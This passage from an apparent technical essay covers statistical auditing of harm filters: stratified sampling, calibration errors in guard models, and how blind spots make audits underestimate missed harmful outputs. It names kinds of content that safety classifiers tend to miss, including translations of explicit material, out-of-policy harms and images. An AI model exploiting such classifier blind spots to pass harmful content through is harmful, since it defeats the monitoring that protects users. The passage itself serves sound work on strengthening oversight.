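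The gains depend on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. On DMLab Frames, the predicted accuracies for items CLIP got right mostly overlapped with those for items it got wrong. Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the predictions with labels for half of each dataset and did not count those labels in the budget. An evaluator starting without labels would therefore save less.

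Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling when the predictions were not calibrated. On one set of photographs, the formula put too few labels in the stratum where CLIP seemed almost certain to be right, and CLIP made more mistakes there than predicted. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation unless the predictions are well calibrated.

### Measuring the error of an estimate

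On a fully labelled benchmark, researchers can measure the error of the estimates by repeating an evaluation thousands of times and comparing the results with the true value. In practice, an evaluator has only one sample, so Berrada and colleagues propose estimating the error from that sample with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of the same size from the weighted losses $v_m\ell_m$, with replacement, and average it. They do this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages as the estimate of the squared error. In their tests, approximate 95% intervals built this way contained the true squared error 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels.

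The bootstrap can only reuse losses already in the sample, so when rare failures with large weights are missing, its error estimate is far too small, as is the normal approximation's.

The choice of error measure also affects which method looks best. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, point out that root mean squared error combines bias and variance in one number, so a biased method can score well if its estimates vary little. On the image collection ImageNet, an active method's error stayed at 0.042 as the number of labels rose from 60 to 80, while that of random sampling fell from 0.049 to 0.046. The active method had the lower error at both budgets, but nearly all of its error was bias, which the extra labels did not reduce. This is why studies should report bias separately. The active method was Bayesian and did not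 use LURE's weights, so the result is not evidence against LURE.

Berrada and colleagues report the median squared error over repeated runs, as does *Active Testing*. This is probably harmless on a benchmark, but when failures are rare it can favour the wrong design, because the few audits with enormous errors barely affect the median. The design that used 2,500 of its 3,000 reviews near the threshold has a mean squared error more than six times that of a uniform audit, but a median squared error about 64% lower. Most audits under that design find no failures with large weights and give estimates about 180 too low, while a typical uniform audit is off by nearly 290.

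### From common errors to rare failures

Benchmark errors are common enough that the best sampling rates are similar across strata. If a target gets 10% of the items in one stratum wrong and 40% in another, Neyman's formula gives the second a sampling rate only 1.6 times as high. For the million outputs, the best rates in the highest and lowest bands differ by a factor of 14, and Liu and colleagues' constant of 0.75 would remove most of that difference. Even with the true failure rates in place of $p_h$, their formula would assign 35, 276 and 2,689 reviews to the three bands. The standard error would be 340, compared with 354 for proportional allocation and 242 for Neyman's.

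Semantic entropy is also too coarse for this purpose. If a language model judged each output ten times, it would call most outputs harmless all ten times. An output with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful verdict would almost always be in the same stratum as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The tenfold savings that Fogliato and colleagues found won't carry over either. They require predictions close to 0 or 1, and a filter has already removed the outputs it scored as likely failures. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is at a 10% chance of failure, no unflagged output has a predicted chance above 10%. Using those scores in the difference estimator or for proportional stratification can then save at most about a tenth of the reviews in a random sample. With the failure rates of the million outputs, the saving is about 1%. Reviewing high-scoring outputs at a higher rate can exceed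 this limit, and Neyman allocation saves more than half of the reviews with the same failure rates.

Sampling in proportion to expected loss is a poor rule for rare failures. *Active Testing* and Berrada and colleagues treat it as the ideal, but it is ideal only if the surrogate knows each loss exactly. When the losses are uncertain, the same derivation as in the YouTube case gives

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{E[\ell^2 \mid x]}.$$

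For losses of 0 and 1, this is the square-root rule. The expected-loss rule would instead sample in proportion to the failure rate, which is no more precise than uniform sampling. It has a similar problem with log loss. Suppose both models give the most likely answer to one item a probability of 99%, and give two answers to another item 50% each. The expected-loss rule makes the second item 12 times as likely to be sampled as the first, but the best ratio is 1.5. *Active Testing* still reports large savings when estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because its minimum sampling probability and cautious surrogate made the sampling more even than the rule implies.

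The auditor can still borrow the idea of using a second model that makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose such a model rescored the 900,000 low-scoring outputs and picked out 9,000 that contained half of the band's 90 failures. Treating those 9,000 as a separate stratum would lower the standard error under Neyman allocation from 242 to 205, so the auditor could match the original standard error with about 28% fewer reviews. The second model would have to run on every low-scoring output, but Berrada and colleagues' results suggest that it could be smaller than the filter. It would need to recognise some of the failures that the filter scored low, and a model trained on the same examples might share the filter's mistakes.

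## Harm filters: failures that the score places far from the threshold

In the running example, 200 of the 380 missed failures were among the 10,000 unflagged outputs closest to the threshold. Sampling by score works well when failures are close to the threshold. But a harm filter may also give low scores to some kinds of failure, and an audit that favours high scores will then review few of those failures. Most of the evidence comes from tests of guard models, language models trained as harm filters, which often make mistakes with high confidence.

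### Confident mistakes

A guard model usually answers with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, it computes a number for each word, $z_s$ and $z_u$, and the score is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}.$$

The guard's confidence in its verdict is $p$ if it answers "unsafe" and $1-p$ if it answers "safe". To test whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

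$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a guard averages 95% confidence in a bin but is right 80% of the time, the gap there is 15 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for user prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for model responses; anything above 10% is usually considered poor. On one set of prompts, three of the guard models gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. On a set of harmful requests, Meta's original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1%, which means it passed many of them with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on the same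 set.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. One guard's ECE was 3.0% on one model's responses and 30.1% on another's. If an operator uses an old filter with a new model, the same score may therefore correspond to a different probability that a response is harmful, much as Pinterest's scores can lose accuracy when content changes.

Newer guards have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found average ECEs between 9.5% and 25.8% for 12 existing guards on seven benchmarks, and 8.8% for their own guard. They also report log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE (12.6% and 12.7%), but their log losses are 0.50 and 1.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

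A filter can have a low ECE on live traffic and still have a blind spot. If it gave all 900,000 low-scoring outputs in the example a score of exactly 0, and 300 of them were failures, it would miss all 300. Its confidence on these outputs would be 100% and its accuracy 99.97%, so they would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the ECE.

Some guards' scores are nearly useless for forming strata. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were at 0 or 1. If live scores had the same distribution, at most about 2,000 of a million unflagged outputs would have a score in between. An auditor who can review 3,000 outputs could check all of those and draw the other 1,000 at random from the 998,000 tied at 0, giving each a weight of 998. Storing $z_u$ and $z_s$ instead of a rounded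 probability might separate the tied outputs, but the resulting order might not be informative. When Na set the threshold so that this guard flagged only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

Auditors who concentrate on outputs near the threshold assume that most mistakes are there. Na and Hu tested something close to this assumption in *Safety-Flag*. They set aside the half of the items about which a model was least confident and measured the error rate on the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

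| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half | Share of all errors in that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard (Na's own guard) | 17.2% | 5.5% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

The share of errors in the confident half would be 50% if confidence carried no information. The last three are general-purpose language models that Hu asked to act as moderators. OLMo is the most relevant to an audit of unflagged outputs, because about 85% of its errors were misses, while the other two made more false alarms than misses. It also has the largest share of errors in the confident half. Counting half of the items as near the threshold is generous, since the stratum nearest the threshold in the running example holds only 1% of the outputs. More of the errors would lie outside a stratum that small.

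Recalibrating the score does not bring these errors closer to the threshold in rank. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides $z_u - z_s$ by a constant that the developer fits to labelled items. Hu found that the best constants for six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and that using them cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.20. But the items stay in the same order, so a failure among the lowest-scoring 900,000 of a million outputs remains there. Hu also fitted the constants to test sets in which about half of the items were harmful. On live traffic, where harm is rare, a recalibrated score of 0.20 would greatly overstate the chance of failure.

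### Misses that share a topic or a format

Some of a guard's misses can be predicted from the harms it was built to detect. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories. A guard isn't built to give high scores to harms outside its policy, even if the operator's rules forbid them.

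The format of the content can matter as much as its topic. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard that accepts images, had an F1 score of 0.48 out of 100 on a set of harmful images, which Na describes as a near-total failure. According to *UniGuard* (2026), an uncalibrated guard's confidence scores are not stable across interfaces, so score bands that an auditor sets for chat may not suit outputs from AI agents. Hu's benchmark contains only English, so it doesn't measure misses in other languages.

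Benchmarks can show what kinds of harmful content a guard misses, but not how common that content is in an operator's traffic. Anthropic looked for misses in its own traffic with Clio, a system that uses language models to summarise conversations and group them into clusters by topic. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service, and had a language model rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

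The two measures broadly agreed (their correlation across clusters was 0.71), but some clusters with high ratings had few flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy forbids. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

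The other 69% of the role-play conversations were not necessarily violations, because a cluster's title may not fit everything in it. The ratings also came from another language model, whose judgments the researchers treated as correct. Tamkin and colleagues point out that even when the classifiers missed a real violation, the user may not have obtained harmful content, because Claude may have refused. The comparison used flags rather than scores, so the missed conversations could have scored just below the threshold or far below it. The translations are the best evidence of a blind spot, because those misses share a feature unrelated to how explicit the text is.

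Clio's findings describe kinds of misses but do not estimate their total number. Scores on labelled test sets do not estimate it either. For example, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for a model that classifies text according to a written policy. Dobi and colleagues explain that Pinterest keeps its total confidential, but YouTube publishes its violation rate, so a company can run this kind of audit and publish the result.

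### The same 380 failures in different places

The next table shows how a blind spot affects an audit. It keeps the million unflagged outputs, the 380 failures and the 3,000 reviews, but varies how many failures are in each stratum. With an accurate score, 350 failures are near the threshold, 30 are in the middle and none have low scores. With a blind spot, 40 are near the threshold, 40 are in the middle and 300 have low scores. The designs are those of the original example, and the Neyman row uses the split that was best there (317, 644 and 2,039 reviews). "SE" is the standard error of the estimated total.

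| Design | Found, original | SE, original | Found, accurate score | SE, accurate score | Found, blind spot | SE, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.1 | 356 | 1.1 | 356 | 1.1 | 356 |
| Equal split | 21.1 | 302 | 35.3 | 78 | 4.8 | 523 |
| Neyman split for the original | 7.2 | 242 | 11.3 | 122 | 2.2 | 373 |
| Mostly near threshold | 50.4 | 912 | 87.6 | 90 | 10.2 | 1,646 |

When the score is accurate, the equal split finds 31 times as many failures as a uniform audit and is more than four times as precise. When the score has a blind spot, the equal split still finds about four times as many failures, but its estimate is much less precise than the uniform audit's. The three strata contribute variances of about 398, 3,598 and 269,910, so the low-scoring stratum accounts for more than 98% of the total variance. The design that puts most of its reviews near the threshold finds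 nine times as many failures as the uniform audit, but its standard error is more than four times the true number of failures.

An auditor who could stratify only by score would gain little from knowing about the blind spot in advance. The best split would then be 100, 300 and 2,600 reviews, with a standard error of 346. That split is close to a uniform audit's and only 3% more precise.

All of these estimates are still unbiased. The equal split's estimate averages 380 across audits, but it is almost never close to 380 in a single audit. In about 72% of audits, the reviewers see no low-scoring failure, and the estimate averages 80. In the other 28%, they see at least one, each with a weight of 900, and the estimate averages about 1,140.

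The circus statistician in Basu's fable had a more extreme version of this problem. If all 50 elephants in *The Circus Example* weighed the same, the estimates would average the correct total of 50 elephants' weight, but 49 of those 50 would come from the 1% of draws that select an elephant other than Sambo. In the audit, 300 of the 380 failures in the average estimate come from the 28% of audits that find a low-scoring failure.

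The owner's plan to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 was biased, but it would have come close to the true total if Sambo was still of average weight, as he had been in records from three years earlier. An auditor could similarly add up the filter's predicted probabilities of failure without reviewing any outputs. The sum would barely vary from month to month, but it would leave out most of the failures in a blind spot, and nothing in the calculation would show that they were missing.

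The equal-split audit gives little warning either. In about 46% of audits, reviewers find failures only near the threshold. In those audits they typically find four, which gives an estimated total of 40 and a 95% interval from about 1 to 79. Across all audits, the usual interval contains the true total only about a third of the time.

A blind spot can also make a filter seem to improve. Suppose there are 380 failures in each of two quarters, distributed as in the accurate-score case in the first and as in the blind-spot case in the second. The first audit would probably estimate between about 300 and 460 failures, and the second would most likely estimate fewer than 100. The operator would report a large fall in harm even though the number of failures had not changed. Retraining could cause part of such a shift, because an audit that favours high scores supplies mostly examples from near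 the threshold, and a filter trained on them may keep missing failures far from it.

### What an operator can claim after a clean sample

A safety claim usually needs an upper limit, such as "at most 500 harmful outputs went through last month". If a share $p$ of the low-scoring outputs are failures, the chance that 1,000 random reviews there find none is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

The chance of finding no failures in the sample falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, or about 2,700 of the 900,000 outputs. An auditor who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the stratum contains fewer than about 2,700 failures. When a sample contains no failures, this upper limit is roughly three times the weight of each reviewed output, here 3 × 900.

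A uniform audit of 3,000 outputs supports a stronger claim than the equal split, even if it finds a failure, because the equal split moves 1,700 reviews out of the low-scoring stratum. The uniform audit's 95% upper limit for the whole pile is about 1,600 failures if it finds one and about 1,000 if it finds none.

In the running example, the filter correctly flagged 620 failures and its actual false negative rate is 38%. The typical equal-split audit described above would estimate 40 missed failures, which gives a rate of 40/660, or 6%. The limit of 2,700 for the low-scoring stratum alone allows a rate above 80%. An operator who published the 6% without that limit would be making a claim about 900,000 outputs based mostly on reviews of the other 100,000.

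Lowering the limit takes many reviews. To claim fewer than 500 low-scoring failures, an auditor needs about 5,400 clean reviews in that stratum. If the stratum contains 300 failures, a sample of that size will come back clean only about one time in six. Usually reviewers will find at least one failure, and the limit will be about 800 or more even though the true count is below 500.

Operators who audit regularly can combine their results. Nine equal-split audits review 9,000 low-scoring outputs, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300 failures. If none of the 9,000 is a failure, the limit falls to about 300. Combining audits works only if the filter and the traffic stay much the same throughout. If they change, the combined result applies to an average over the whole period and may hide a recent blind spot.

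### Guaranteeing reviews for low scores

The simplest protection is to guarantee low-scoring outputs a share of the reviews. One way is to set a minimum sampling rate. In the table below, that minimum is half the rate of a uniform audit, so the low-scoring stratum gets 1,350 reviews and the other two share the rest equally. Another way is to use half the reviews for a uniform sample and divide the other half equally among the strata, which is a form of the defensive importance sampling used for YouTube's estimates.

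| Design | Reviews near threshold, middle, low | Found, original | SE, original | Found, blind spot | SE, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 21.1 | 302 | 4.8 | 523 |
| Minimum rate | 825, 825, 1,350 | 17.5 | 269 | 4.1 | 453 |
| Half reserved for a uniform sample | 515, 635, 1,850 | 11.1 | 246 | 3.0 | 390 |
| Uniform | about 30, 270, 2,700 | 1.1 | 356 | 1.1 | 356 |

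If the failures are where they were in the original example, the minimum rate reduces the number found by 17% and the reserved sample reduces it by 47%. Both make the estimate more precise, because even in that example the equal split gave the low-scoring stratum too few reviews. With a blind spot, both are much more precise than the equal split but less precise than a uniform audit. Reviewing only the top scores, as laboratories did with Pap smears, would miss the low-scoring failures entirely.

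The guarantees make reviewers more likely to find a failure in the blind spot. The chance of finding at least one of the 300 low-scoring failures is 28% with the equal split, 36% with the minimum rate, 46% with the reserved sample and 59% with a uniform audit. If reviewers find none, the upper limit on the number of failures in that stratum is about 2,700 with the equal split, 2,000 with the minimum rate, 1,500 with the reserved sample and 1,000 with a uniform audit.

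The auditor can also analyse the reserved half of the sample on its own, without using the score. A single month's half sample has a standard error of about 500, which is too imprecise to check the main estimate. Over several years, though, the reviews would build up an independent record of where failures occur. The auditor could also use this record to test a new filter, because the old filter's scores did not affect each output's chance of selection.

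### Strata from other signals

The auditor needs many guaranteed reviews because they are spread over 900,000 outputs. If the failures in a blind spot share a topic, language or format, the auditor can put outputs with that feature in a separate stratum and sample it more heavily.

Suppose that 45,000 of the low-scoring outputs are translations, and that they contain 240 of the 300 failures. The auditor reviews 500 outputs near the threshold, 500 in the middle, 500 translations and 1,500 of the remaining low-scoring outputs. The audit finds 5.0 failures on average, about as many as the equal split, and the standard error is 252 instead of 523. About 94% of these audits find at least one low-scoring failure. If the auditor sampled the 2,000 low-scoring outputs without a separate stratum for translations, the standard error would be 378 and the audit would find 2.9 failures on average.

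If the guess is wrong and the 300 failures are spread evenly over the low-scoring outputs, the standard error is 414, somewhat higher than the 378 without the extra stratum. The main drawback of this design is that it finds fewer failures. If the failures are placed as in the original example, with the low-scoring ones spread evenly, it finds 10.7, about half as many as the equal split, though its standard error is lower (263 versus 302).

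The auditor has to record the feature for every output, but many features are easy to obtain. Logs record whether an output came from a chat or an agent and whether it included an image. The filter's written policy shows which harms it was not built to detect. Grouping conversations by topic requires a language model, but the cost can be small. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for a Clio run on 100,000 conversations, which implies about $440 for 900,000. Clusters with high concern ratings and few flags, like the translations of explicit content, are good candidates for extra reviews.

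The auditor can also sample more heavily where a second classifier disagrees with the filter. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guard's decision is correct. When the researchers sorted decisions into five equal groups by this prediction, the share of correct decisions rose from the lowest group to the highest for every pairing of guard and second model. This is encouraging, but a fifth of the low-scoring outputs is 180,000, so the second model has to pick out a much smaller group when failures are rare.

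Suppose a second classifier picks out 9,000 low-scoring outputs that contain 150 of the 300 failures. With the same split of reviews as for the translations, the audit would find 10.8 failures, twice as many as with the translation stratum, because this group has a higher failure rate. But the standard error would be 316 instead of 252, because 150 failures would remain among the other low-scoring outputs, where failures have large weights, compared with 60 for the translation stratum. For finding examples, the better signal is the one that picks out the group with the highest failure rate. For estimating the total, it is usually the one that captures the largest share of the low-scoring failures.

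Two classifiers with different designs can still miss the same harmful outputs if they share training data. Lek and colleagues' guard judges text by comparing how well the model can reconstruct it if it is assumed to be safe and if it is assumed to be unsafe. But they trained it partly on the dataset released with WildGuard, so its disagreements with WildGuard may reveal fewer misses than the difference in design suggests. Topic and format labels avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's judgment of harm.

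Neither kind of signal will find failures that have nothing in common. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In the translation example, 60 failures remain among the other 855,000 low-scoring outputs, or one in 14,250. An audit that reviewed 1,500 of these outputs would miss all 60 failures about nine times out of ten, and finding none would still be consistent with about 1,700 failures among the 855,000.
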